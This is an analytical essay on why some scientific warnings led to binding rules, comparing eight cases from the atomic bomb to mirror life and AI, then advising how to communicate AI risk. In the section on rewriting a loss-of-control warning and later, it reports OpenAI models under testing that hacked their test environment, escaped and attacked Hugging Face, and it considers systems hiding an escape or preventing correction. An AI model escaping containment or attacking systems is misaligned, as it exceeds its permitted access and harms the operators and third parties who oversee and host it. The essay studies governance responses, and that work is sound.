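Most of the criticism has been about ordinary germs. The American Society for Microbiology said the broad definitions would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news story from the University of Minnesota's CIDRAP. Lipsitch, who had wanted tighter rules since 2014, thought officials could apply the new ones in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive", as quoted in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen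 Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026).

### Merit or COVID-19?

The mirror-life warning probably influenced the footnote. The 2025 executive order listed the same seven outcomes without mentioning mirror organisms, so officials added the mention during the following fourteen months. By then the scientists had briefed the White House and the NIH, and the phrase "creation of mirror organisms" matches what the scientists wanted to prevent. The policy does not cite their paper, but it is hard to see where else the idea would have come from.

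Officials were already writing a ban, with penalties and a review board, because of gain-of-function research and the argument over COVID-19. Adding mirror life took one sentence and drew almost no objections, since no American laboratory was known to be trying to make it. In Kingdon's terms, the scientists had a finished proposal ready when other concerns opened a policy window.

British officials heard the same warning from the same scientists, but they had no such ban in preparation, and the main public funder only amended its guidance. This suggests that the warning alone would have led to pledges from funders and perhaps some official advice, but no binding rule so soon. One comparison cannot prove this, because American funders might have agreed on a formal condition later without the White House.

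Some critics of gain-of-function research suspect that the mirror-life warning was a distraction. GMWatch quotes a physician who called it "virtue signalling", and reports the complaint that a hypothetical danger decades away let scientists avoid asking where COVID-19 came from and how to regulate existing research. This is unfair to at least one leading author, Relman, who signed a 2021 letter to *Science* asking for a serious investigation of whether the virus came from a laboratory. The warning also did not protect gain-of-function research, since the same policy restricted both that and mirror-life research.

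The ban on mirror organisms has little organised opposition, but it is now a footnote in a policy that many microbiologists want to change. A later president could replace the whole policy, as Trump replaced Biden's, and drop the footnote without anyone having decided that mirror bacteria were safe. If that happened, the private funders' pledges would still stand.

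## Which features went with action

The eight cases contain ten warnings, because nanotechnology and biology account for two each. Seven led to a binding rule, though several of these rules fell far short of what the warners wanted. The table grades the features that might explain the differences and counts the years from the date beside each warning to the first rule.

| Warning | Highest outcome | Years to first rule | Request | Addressee with power | Warners' standing in the field | Visible harm before the rule | Cost of complying | Rivalry between states |
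|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1934 | Binding rule, inside the US only | 12 | Narrow for secrecy, broad for international control | Yes | High | Hiroshima | High | Severe |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Binding rule | Under 1 | Narrow | Yes | High | None | Low | Slight |
| CFCs, 1974 | Binding rule, then a treaty | 1 in Oregon, 4 nationally, 13 for the treaty | Narrow | Yes | High | None until 1985 | Low for sprays, higher for other uses | Commercial |
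| Nuclear winter, 1983 | Funded study | No rule | Precise but very large | Yes | High | None | Very high | Severe |
| Self-replicating machines, 1986 | Funded study | No rule | Mostly broad | No | Mixed | None | High | Moderate |
| Nanoparticles, 2004 | Binding rule | 2 in Berkeley, 9 in the EU | Narrow | Yes | High | In animal tests only | Low | Slight |
| Essays on AI, 1951–2014 | Funded study | No rule | Usually none | No | Mixed | None | Unclear | Slight |
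| AI since 2015 | Binding rule | Almost 9 | From vague to very large | Sometimes | High | Little | Low for disclosure, high for a pause | Severe |
| Gain-of-function research, 2011 | Binding rule | Under 1 for reviews, 3 for a funding halt | Narrow | Yes | High, but divided | None before the first rule; unrelated accidents and COVID-19 (origin disputed) before later ones | High for researchers | Slight |
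| Mirror life, 2024 | Binding rule | Under 2 | Narrow | Yes | High | None | Very low | Slight |

Anyone who grades these cases already knows how they ended, and hindsight makes some judgements look easier than they were. DuPont stressed the cost of giving up CFC sprays at the time, though that cost now seems small. The features also tend to occur together, since scientists who work in a field are more likely to know which experiments to stop and which agency pays for them. Ten warnings are too few to separate these influences by counting, so it is more useful to compare cases that were alike in most respects.

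### Ozone and nuclear winter

Atmospheric scientists used models to predict both ozone loss and nuclear winter, publicised their findings and told governments what to do. Nobody had observed any damage when the United States banned most CFC sprays in 1978, or when Congress began funding research on nuclear winter. The two warnings were alike in expert standing, audience and lack of visible harm, so these features cannot explain why only the ozone warning had led to a rule by then.

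Cost and rivalry explain the different responses to warnings about CFCs and nuclear weapons much better. A company could replace CFCs with another propellant or a pump and go on selling the same product. The United States had no such replacement for nuclear deterrence, and cutting its arsenal alone would have left it facing the Soviet one. When it banned CFC sprays on its own, American producers lost some of their world market, but the ban did not endanger the country.

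Scientific disagreement may have mattered too. Richard Clarke, a former National Security Council official who has written about ignored warnings, said in a talk at MIT that decision-makers ask, "Who else believes you?", according to MIT News. The National Academy supported Molina and Rowland in 1976, while specialists were openly disputing how severe a nuclear winter would be by 1986. But the Pentagon had already refused to change its policy in 1985. The chemists also had critics, and the government banned CFC sprays sooner than the Academy advised.

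Ozone and nuclear winter are less useful cases for judging how much visible harm matters to a treaty. The ozone hole helped bring about the Montreal Protocol, but only a war could have provided a comparable test of the nuclear winter theory.

### Recombinant DNA, nanotechnology and mirror life

Public agencies paid for much of the early research on both recombinant DNA and nanotechnology, and neither had caused the harm people feared. Berg's group asked for a pause in two types of experiment that laboratories were already planning, while Joy asked humanity to give up whole fields because of machines that nobody could build. Joy may have failed because his request was so broad or because the danger was so remote.

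Mirror life helps to separate these explanations because its danger was also remote. The 2024 group thought mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, yet 19 months later the US government barred federal funding for creating them. Governments evidently can restrict a distant technology. But a narrow request was not enough to secure action. In 2000 Robert Freitas asked for a moratorium on only one class of experiments with artificial life, and no government adopted it. The mirror-life group had advantages that Freitas lacked, including many expert signatories and briefings for officials who were soon writing a policy on dangerous biology.

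Nanotechnology's public funders might have had some influence over private laboratories as well. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that when a public agency restricts research, its decision also influences people it does not fund. Most biotechnology companies did follow the NIH guidelines voluntarily. Joy's critics therefore seem to have been too quick to treat private research as a reason not to try anything.

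### Mirror life and gain-of-function research

Both warnings in biology concerned identifiable experiments and were addressed to public funders. Restricting mirror life was less burdensome and less controversial, but gain-of-function research came under federal rules more than a decade earlier. The rule on mirror life was a footnote to a later policy on gain-of-function research.

A light burden and wide agreement were therefore not enough to produce a rule. Gain-of-function research also involved actual experiments, and laboratory accidents and then COVID-19 repeatedly brought it back to officials' attention. Resistance from virologists probably weakened the earlier rules, but it did not stop President Trump from suspending funding in 2025. A rule can evidently place a heavy burden on the people it restricts, provided that the officials who make it are willing to accept that burden.

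### AI before and after 2022

I. J. Good had described an intelligence explosion by 1965, and Musk and Altman were both warning about superintelligence by 2015. But the first binding rules on the most powerful AI models came only after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. ChatGPT made the technology familiar to legislators and let them see which products and companies a law might cover, even though it had not caused a disaster.

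Other things had changed besides the release of ChatGPT. More of the field's leaders were now issuing warnings, and they were asking governments for specific measures such as audits and regulators. European negotiators had also begun work on general-purpose models six months before ChatGPT appeared. Institutions acted when working products and more specific requests were both present, so the comparison cannot establish how much each contributed.

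California's two AI safety bills offer a better test of whether cost affects action. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 but a year later signed SB 53, which left out the stricter bill's audits and liability provisions. Both bills had the same sponsor, concerned the same danger and went to the same governor, so neither the warning nor its recipient can explain the different result. An expert report published between the two decisions may have helped SB 53, but companies' objections to SB 1047 seem to have mattered more.

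### Which features survive

For all seven rules, some authority had power over the activity and was willing to accept the drawbacks of using it. This is close to a truism, since every rule needs a rule-maker, but it does exclude some common explanations. The warners did not have to name the authority, because the 2023 extinction statement was addressed to no one in particular and still influenced officials. The authority also did not have to control every rival, as long as it was willing to act only at home.

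The quickest rules were conditions on funding for biology research. The NIH could impose its guidelines within months because it already paid for most of the work. Rules that relied on an existing law were less consistently quick. Biden's order on AI came within a year of ChatGPT's release, but the EU took nine years to require labels for nano-ingredients in cosmetics.

A narrow request makes action more likely but is not necessary. The 2023 pause letter called for a moratorium, among other things, and legislators eventually passed disclosure rules. Somebody still had to turn the warning into a workable law. When the people who issue a warning leave this to others, companies and their lobbyists have more opportunity to decide what the law omits.

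Visible harm also helps, but it isn't necessary. Of the seven first rules, only the Atomic Energy Act came after large, visible harm from the technology. Harm seems to matter more for international agreement, and it can revive a stalled campaign, as the ozone hole did.

Rivalry between states blocked international limits more than domestic ones. Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act in the same year that talks with the Soviet Union failed. Rivals did agree to ban biological weapons in the 1972 convention, but the United States had already decided to give up its own. No rival states in the eight cases agreed to give up a technology that either still considered vital to its security.

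The effect of expert standing is hard to assess because almost all the warners had it. Beckwith and Shapiro's failed warning about genetics in 1969 shows that it isn't enough. Fame is an even poorer predictor of action. Sagan and Bostrom both reached very large audiences, but neither obtained a rule. Some publicity was useful, since Molina and Rowland needed a press conference before the National Academy took up the issue, but the cases show little effect from additional fame.

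### Slow action in other fields

The EU's European Environment Agency has assembled a much longer record of delay. Its first volume, published in 2001, contained 14 case studies of hazards such as asbestos, industrial chemicals and overfishing. The agency asked each author when the first credible warning appeared, what regulators did, what their choices cost and what others could learn. The volume's concluding chapter, *Twelve late lessons*, reports that effective action often took years or decades, and sometimes more than a century.

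Some officials never received the information they needed, and others discounted what they heard for economic or political reasons. British officials also made the mistake of treating a lack of research on mad cow disease as reassurance. They told people there was no evidence that cows passed the disease to their calves, but scientists did not begin studying the question until 1989, three years after they identified the disease. The research eventually showed that cows did pass it on. DuPont had similarly treated the absence of measured ozone loss as a reason to wait.

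The editors also thought that regulators could have been more careful about CFCs before anyone knew how they destroyed ozone. The chemicals were artificial, lasted for decades and spread around the world, so any problem would take many years to disappear. This helps with Collingridge's dilemma, because officials can sometimes judge whether a mistake would be reversible without knowing exactly what it would be.

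A second volume, the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), added leaded petrol, mercury poisoning, tobacco smoke and other cases. Its introduction attributes delay to unfamiliar problems, poorly evaluated evidence, opposition from business and established scientists, and institutions that favour the status quo. These explanations fit the CFC dispute well but Joy's essay less so, since no industry was selling assemblers. Most of the agency's cases involved products that were already in use and had often already harmed people or wildlife. The eight cases mostly concern warnings made at an earlier stage, when officials had less evidence but usually faced fewer established businesses.

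Other research asks when people restrain their own work. Loke, in *Case studies of self-governance to reduce technology risk*, collected 20 possible examples and spent an hour or two reviewing each. Loke scored them on whether private groups led the effort, whether the risks fell on other people and whether technology was involved, then studied six in more detail. The two most successful were the physicists' secrecy campaign of 1939–40 and Asilomar. Restraint seemed more likely when:

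- the risk was prominent;
- the field was small;
- respected scientists supported it;
- "gatekeepers" such as journals or large customers supported it;
- governments seemed likely to intervene if nobody else did.

Loke's scores were subjective, as the study acknowledges, and several of the six cases came from biotechnology. The physicists also acted without any threat of regulation, so such a threat cannot be necessary for action. The most useful finding is that governments often turned voluntary restraint into rules later. The NIH did so after Asilomar, and Congress did so for atomic secrets in 1946. But official involvement does not always make a standard stricter. After companies that make synthetic DNA agreed to screen orders, the US government published guidance weaker than either of the industry's standards.

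### Turning a crisis into a treaty

Comparisons of Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19 suggest that a crisis is more likely to produce a treaty when an institution can bring countries together, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, political interests are compatible and a remedy is ready to use. After Chernobyl, the International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and diplomatic standing to draft two conventions within five months. The Fukushima accident of 2011 received the same top severity rating but led only to a non-binding plan.

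These conditions are reasonable, but they don't all have to be fully met before governments act. When governments signed the Montreal Protocol, scientists had not yet settled the cause of the ozone hole, and substitutes for many CFC uses were still years from large-scale production. Two of the five conditions were therefore only partly met in one of the best examples of success. Governments needed enough agreement about the danger and a believable prospect of substitutes, but not certainty about either.

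The size of a crisis also does not reliably predict whether institutions will act, as the response to Dolly the sheep suggested. Fukushima contributed to Germany's decision to close its reactors, although AI Impacts expects any increase in cancer from the accident to be too small to detect. The bombing of Hiroshima caused enormous harm but did not lead to international control of nuclear weapons.

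Failed diplomacy may still have some later value. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of studies that compare nuclear weapons with AI, finds that researchers mostly draw cautionary lessons from the Baruch Plan, though some argue that it widened the range of proposals people consider possible. The weaker agency founded in 1957 offers some support for this, but it came eleven years after the plan and did not control the weapons of countries that already had them.

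### False alarms

Studies of ignored warnings usually start with hazards that turned out to be real, which makes inaction look worse than it would if they also included mistaken warnings. The European Environment Agency recognised this problem and asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution for its first volume, but received none that it considered suitable.

In the second volume, Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, examined 88 cases that critics had described as over-regulation. They accepted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted and later evidence showed with at least 67 per cent confidence that the suspected risk was not real. Four passed:

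- a 1971 US decision to plant extra maize in anticipation of a crop disease;
- a 1977 US requirement for warning labels on the sweetener saccharin;
- the 1976 US vaccination programme against swine flu;
- US reluctance to allow food irradiation.

About a third of the 88 cases involved real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. In most of the others, nobody had regulated the supposed danger, critics had considered only part of it, or the action had created a different risk.

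The swine flu programme shows how quickly a government can act on a warning. In January 1976 a dozen soldiers at a New Jersey base caught a new strain of flu, and one died. Experts feared a repeat of the 1918 pandemic, and President Ford committed $135 million to vaccinating the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated before officials recognised that the epidemic was not coming, and the programme caused some deaths. One member of the expert committee had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the danger was clearer, but the committee did not seriously discuss this.

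The 88 cases were complaints, many from the same few authors, rather than a sample of precautionary rules, so four mistakes out of 88 does not mean that only 5 per cent of such rules are unnecessary. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected that Hansen and Tickner counted risks as real on weak grounds, for example by treating deliberately cautious regulatory assumptions as facts. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify some cases differently. Their study is good evidence that critics exaggerate particular examples, but weak evidence about how often governments overreact.

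Mistaken warnings seem to be much more common than four in 88. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used decades of later evidence to review 31 public alarms about technology and health from 1948 to 1971. He judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources. Warnings that came from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from government officials or campaigners. Publicity was unrelated to whether a warning was true, so it is a poor guide to accuracy as well as to action.

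If about two in five alarms were mistaken, a government that acted on all of them would often have wasted money or done harm. The alarms were mostly ordinary health scares, so the proportion may not apply to warnings of global catastrophe. But among the eight cases, the strictest early rules on common laboratory *E. coli* also look unnecessary in hindsight, although the scientists had good reason to start cautiously. And in the 26 years since Joy's essay, nobody has needed protection from the self-replicating machines it warned about.

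### How far "rarely" is true

The table cannot show how often warnings lead to action, even though most of its rows end in a rule. It lists only famous cases, so it leaves out both forgotten warnings and those that engineers or regulators dealt with quietly. *Social Control of Technological Risks* argues that most successes in managing environmental and safety risks involved familiar kinds of pollution or energy use, where regulators understood how the harm occurred even if the technology was new. Such successes seldom become famous stories about scientists.

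Books about ignored experts have a similar bias. In *Warnings*, Clarke and R. P. Eddy studied people who had correctly predicted disasters such as Hurricane Katrina, then identified 24 factors for judging new predictions. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, lists some of them, including a danger that has never occurred before, officials who cannot follow the technical evidence, and a warner with an off-putting personality. At least one of these factors, the lack of precedent, did not prevent action on recombinant DNA. Without a comparison group of people whose predictions were wrong, it is also difficult to know whether the factors distinguish good warnings from bad ones.

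The closest thing to a broad sample comes from *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005), though the study was designed to find out which of the two was more cautious. The researchers thought that studying famous disputes was "an invitation to bias and error", so they combined hundreds of published lists into 2,878 distinct risks and drew 100 at random. They then searched for European and American regulations from 1970 to 2004, and found information on regulation for all but 12 of the 100 risks.

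That result counts against a general claim that governments ignore known dangers. However, the lists came mainly from academic research on how people perceive risk, and they included many familiar hazards of work and transport. Hammitt and colleagues also did not establish when anyone first warned of each risk, so a rule could have come after decades of injuries. They compared how strict the rules were in the two regions but did not measure whether the rules worked. The study suggests that governments eventually regulate most widely recognised risks to some degree, but it does not show that early warnings lead them to do so.

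Whether a warning counts as having led to action also depends on the date of the assessment. In December 2023, AI Impacts recorded no significant policy change from the suspicion that COVID-19 had escaped from a laboratory, but by 2026 that suspicion had helped to produce a funding ban. Brewster and Laskowski's 1992 letter about mirror organisms would have counted as a failure for more than 30 years before its argument prevailed.

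Action could also be rare because few people try to bring it about. AI Impacts raised this possibility when it searched for early efforts against novel risks that leading scientists did not yet take seriously. Its page listed Szilard's patent, the secrecy campaign, Einstein's letter and H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. All four concerned atomic weapons, and Szilard was involved in three. The list is too short to show whether early efforts usually fail, but it suggests that well-documented attempts are uncommon. The best-known essays on AI before 2015 fit this pattern, since most contained no request for government action.

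The claim that early warnings rarely lead to action is therefore unproven for warnings in general, and probably false for dangers that many people recognise and that existing agencies can reduce cheaply. It is easier to defend for warnings that call for large sacrifices. Bohr, the Franck committee, Sagan, Joy and the signatories of the AI pause letter all asked powerful states or companies to give up an advantage that they expected rivals to keep. None succeeded, although they included some of the most famous and best-informed people to issue such warnings.

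## What follows for communicating AI risk

The eight cases suggest five pieces of advice for people who communicate AI risk. Each has exceptions, and the cases are too few to prove any of them, so each comes with a description of the evidence that would count against it.

### Name a request and an addressee

The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA and mirror life told public funders which experiments to stop, and rules followed within two years. American voters also seem to prefer specifics. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) summarises focus groups held by the consultancy Engagious in July and August 2026. Conservatives distrusted the idea of "more regulation" but were more receptive to particular measures, such as compulsory incident reports and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis.

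There are exceptions in both directions, such as the vague but influential extinction statement and Sagan's precise but unsuccessful request. People who make specific requests may also succeed partly because they ask for less. A fair test would compare specific and vague requests of about the same size. If officials adopted the vague ones just as often, the advice to be specific would be wrong.

### Rewriting a warning about loss of control

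A typical general warning might read, "Advanced AI may escape human control, with catastrophic results. Governments must act before it is too late." Many people could sign this, but no official would know what to do next.

A request needs an event that outsiders can recognise, and one occurred in July 2026. Booth (2026) explains in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models hacked the systems around the test, broke out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

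Choosing an addressee is harder. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, might seem the obvious choice. But *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026), a proposal for an early warning system, notes that CAISI has no power to demand incident reports, and neither does the Bureau of Industry and Security, which controls American exports. The request therefore has to go to Congress:

Congress should require the developer of any AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to notify CAISI within 24 hours of discovering that the model has entered a computer system without being told to. The notice should describe the events, their effects and the developer's response.

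The computing threshold is California's. The deadline and the contents of the notice come from *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (2025), which also proposes that the agency coordinate containment when necessary.

Congress has the power to grant the new version, and an official could check whether a company had complied. It would cost developers little and would give officials evidence that companies now hold. Legislators could support it without believing that AI might cause human extinction. In Engagious' first round of focus groups, people supported six safety measures whether or not they worried about future catastrophes. If Congress refused, CAISI could still start with the voluntary pilot that *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* recommends, whereas Joy's request for relinquishment had no comparable fallback.

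But the rewritten request leaves out most of what alarmed the people who made the general warning. It would not slow development, and it would apply only after a system had escaped. The reporting deadline would run from when the developer discovered the problem, so a company with poor monitoring could miss an escape and still comply. Hugging Face reported the July attack to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. A system capable of hiding its escape might never trigger a report.

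A small success could also reduce the pressure for anything larger, as happened after the ban on CFC sprays. People issuing warnings can limit this risk by naming the next step in the same document, such as a power to suspend a model after a serious escape, though fewer people would probably sign it.

### Drafts, uncertainty and politics

The second piece of advice is to draft rules before a trigger event. The scientists who warned about mirror life had a finished proposal when American officials were writing a policy on dangerous biology. However, the Acheson–Lilienthal plan was ready within a year of Hiroshima and still failed, and Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which was a complete bill. A draft helps officials who want to act but do not know how, though it cannot persuade unwilling officials to act. Campaigners could test the value of drafts by publishing dated ones now and checking,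 after the next incident, whether legislators used them.

People who warn about AI risk should also state uncertainty openly, as Berg and colleagues did. Sagan's mistaken forecast about Kuwait's oil fires shows how a public error can damage the credibility of the person who made it. The argument against such openness is that opponents exploit admitted uncertainty, as DuPont and the Pentagon both did.

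A candid warning can still be specific. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. The median estimate was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. Someone warning about AI can give those figures and argue that a 5 per cent chance of such an outcome justifies precautions. Researchers could test whether candour reduces support by showing officials this warning and a more confident one.

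The fourth piece of advice, to keep findings apart from a wider political programme, comes mainly from the nuclear winter case, where opponents could dismiss the warning as part of a campaign for disarmament. But Molina and Rowland also campaigned for their own remedy, and they succeeded. Their example suggests that scientists can ask for action without losing credibility if the action follows closely from their finding and others independently confirm that finding. Sagan's opponents might have attacked him anyway, since his conclusions threatened their strategy.

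### Will a warning make rivals speed up?

Einstein's letter encouraged the American bomb programme, and warnings about AI helped lead to the founding of OpenAI. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions whether talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, and suggests instead that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting rush made people more worried. That is plausible for the years since 2022, but OpenAI's founders were citing the danger seven years before ChatGPT appeared.

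Staying silent is a poor alternative when many people could build the technology. RAND's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* rejects secrecy as infeasible and destabilising, because the materials and skills are available around the world. People who warn about advanced AI can instead avoid presenting it as a prize for whoever builds it first. Rivals have less reason to race for a technology that would endanger its builder, as nuclear winter would endanger the country that launched the attack.

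People warning about AI risk can also propose limits that would bind rivals. Some conservative men in Engagious' groups worried that nothing would restrain China if the United States regulated itself, but most of them supported a binding international agreement. To check whether a warning has backfired, researchers could see if new AI projects cite it as a reason to build.

### How people respond to AI warnings

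Experiments since 2023 show fairly clearly that warnings can change what people say about AI. *Paper Summary*, an account of early research on the American and Dutch public, reports that mass-media items can raise awareness of existential risk. Later studies examined which messages work and what other effects they have.

A frightening message about AI may raise perceived risk more than a hopeful one without winning more support for regulation. *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, by Johanna, describes an Oxford master's dissertation that randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a frightening, hopeful or mixed article about AI, or to a control group. The frightening article raised perceived risk most, with 9 per cent of its readers rating existential risk "extremely high", against 2 per cent of the control group. All three articles increased support for a federal regulator, without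 significant differences between them. Support depended partly on whether readers found the article credible and thought regulation would work. The study used only one article for each tone, and the author advises caution because it tested many things without firm hypotheses.

Warnings can also weaken confidence in a remedy. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, questioned 97 Americans before and after they read articles about severe dangers from AI. Afterwards, the readers viewed AI's effect on society less favourably and had less faith in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was very strong. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's social impact had changed than if they had not, and the equivalent figure for safety testing was about 37. These figures measure the strength of the evidence, not how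 much views changed. The result on loss of control was inconclusive, and this part of the experiment had no control group. Even so, a campaigner who wants compulsory testing has reason to explain why testing would help as well as why AI is dangerous.

Kestin and Soares surveyed people at a Harvard event in March 2026 where Nate Soares, president of MIRI, argued that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the risk rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. It rose by about 12 points among people who knew little about the subject, while none of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates and two lowered theirs. The respondents had chosen to attend and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

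Changing opinions is easier than getting people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages would be most and least likely to make them do something, such as sign a petition. Messages about jobs and children scored highest, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The paper recommends that campaigners mobilise people around such everyday concerns, in the hope of creating demand for wider rules. But because its method ranks messages against each other, it cannot show that a low-scoring message has no effect or that a high-scoring one leads anyone to act.

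A larger experiment gives reason to doubt the advice about jobs. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a fictional politician's pessimistic statement about automation, AI and work. Reading it raised demand for government intervention by 6.7 percentage points but did not significantly affect willingness to sign a petition. Across the whole sample, about 43 per cent said they would sign one, but only around 3 per cent did.

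Leading with jobs or children also carries a political risk, because legislators may respond with a law on chatbots for children and do nothing about loss of control. None of these experiments tested whether concern about one danger from AI leads to rules on another.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics say that warnings about AI's existential risks divert attention from harms it already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, mostly American and some British. Participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. A control group read none.

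The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, readers rated the impact of those harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this result fell just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. In all groups, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

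This is good evidence that an individual reader can worry about more than one thing. It is much weaker evidence about institutions, which have fixed budgets and limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the experiments leave open what happens to agendas, funding and regulators' attention. A ministry with ten AI specialists could assign all of them to catastrophic risk while the public remained as concerned about bias as before. Records of budgets, staff and meetings would be a better test than another survey.

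### What surveys cannot show about institutions

Polls often find majorities for AI regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) is based on a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters, most of whom supported safety measures over a ban or no rules. A politician can infer from such a result that supporting safety measures is unlikely to offend most voters. The result does not show that voters would reward the politician for that support, or that a committee would find time for a bill.

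Trippenbach and colleagues note that when the public ranks an issue low, established interests and institutions do more than voters to determine policy. In their organisation's five-country survey, AI ranked below war, climate change and unemployment. Opinions may also fade before anyone acts on them. Battiston and colleagues resurveyed 2,991 of their participants about two months later and found no remaining effect on policy preferences.

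The rules on recombinant DNA and mirror life began with officials and scientific advisers, whom general polls do not sample. The public mattered more for CFC sprays, because shoppers could change what they bought. Before testing a message on voters, a campaigner should ask whether voters have any influence on the decision. If the campaigner wants a condition attached to funding, a dozen people in one agency may be a better audience.

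### RAND's principles for mirror life

*Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, July 2026) proposes five principles for governments: be accessible, be transparent, use analogies carefully, tailor messages to specific audiences, and anticipate objections and misunderstandings.

All five can apply to AI. A plain description of the Hugging Face attack is more accessible than the phrase "loss of control". Comparisons with nuclear weapons need care because inspectors can count warheads, but anyone can copy a model once its files are public. Tailoring should change which facts come first, but transparency requires the facts themselves to stay the same, since journalists will compare what a group tells conservatives with what it tells liberals. Critics will also predictably object that companies want rules to protect themselves, that China will not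 stop, and that the danger is science fiction.

These principles are expert advice, and the experiments only partly support them. Many researchers also want writers to avoid describing AI in human terms, but Hou and colleagues found that doing so made little immediate difference to readers' opinions.

Parker and colleagues also wrote that governments had not yet set out policy responses to mirror life, but their paper appeared eleven days after the US funding ban. They may have finished writing before the ban, but the timing shows how little publicity a successful request can attract. They want governments to lead the communication, which is less realistic for AI while President Trump dismisses much of the concern.

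### Should anyone wait for a warning shot?

In 2017 Yudkowsky argued that there would be no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking). He began with a 1968 experiment in which smoke seeped into a room where students were filling in forms. Three-quarters of the students who were alone reported it, but only a tenth did when two actors beside them ignored it. Yudkowsky concluded that a fire alarm works largely by making it socially acceptable to leave. He expected no comparable signal for AI, because experts would keep disagreeing about how close it was. In 1939 even Fermi put the chance of a chain reaction in uranium at only about 10 per cent, three years before he built the first reactor.

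People who expect more from incidents can point to the ozone hole, Chernobyl and Engagious' focus groups. The first round of groups used warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. The second used the story of the Hugging Face attack instead, and catastrophic risk then seemed plausible to both. The consultants also changed other parts of the script and did not report how many people took part, so the comparison is only suggestive. Booth reports that many observers had called the attack a "warning shot", but most participants had never heard of it, so it could change their minds only after someone told them about it.

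Others expect governments to misread such events. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, alarmed Americans demanded more spending on science and missiles rather than limits on rockets. An AI cyberattack could similarly persuade governments to buy more AI for defence. Investigators might never establish whether AI had helped someone to start a pandemic, and people could learn to ignore minor incidents after a long series of them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how a warning shot could lead to useful change.

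The July attack supports parts of all three views. It made the danger more vivid, but the White House accord that followed in September was voluntary. Yudkowsky was probably too pessimistic about social acceptance, since heads of AI companies and governments now discuss loss of control openly. He still has a strong argument against waiting for unmistakable evidence, because if a future system could prevent people from correcting it, that evidence might arrive too late to act on.

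Warners could make events less likely to be misread by saying in advance which ones would be significant, what each would show and which rule should follow. The threshold in the rewritten request does this for one kind of escape. If officials ignored a listed event, the warners would at least know that a lack of preparation was not the cause.

### Limits of the analogies

Restraint is harder for AI than it was for the technologies in the more successful cases. When Berg's group asked for a pause, no one was yet selling products made with recombinant DNA. AI companies already have hundreds of millions of users, and their investors expect growth. A limit on future models would cost these companies less than it might seem, because they could keep selling existing products, but they would still lose the revenue they expect from the next generation.

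CFCs were also profitable and widely used, but their makers could sell substitutes for the same purposes. A company that wants the most capable general AI has no obvious substitute for it. Narrower systems could replace it in some jobs, though it is unclear how many customers would accept less capable ones. Firms with good safety methods might also gain from rules that their competitors would struggle to meet, which would give them a motive like DuPont's.

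Control of AI is also more dispersed. The NIH paid for most American research on recombinant DNA, while private companies finance most of the leading AI models. Nuclear weapons involved rival states, and CFCs involved rival firms. AI involves both, so companies can cite their competitors, and governments can cite China, as a reason to continue.

RAND argues that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because containing it afterwards may be impossible. The same could be true of the most extreme AI risk, the first system that people cannot control. But a mirror bacterium would be a clear break from anything before it, whereas AI systems become more capable through a series of releases. Gradual progress gives regulators more chances to learn from smaller failures, though it also makes it harder to define which step to forbid. AI researchers have not agreed on a definition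 as short as the one the biologists gave for the step they wanted to forbid.
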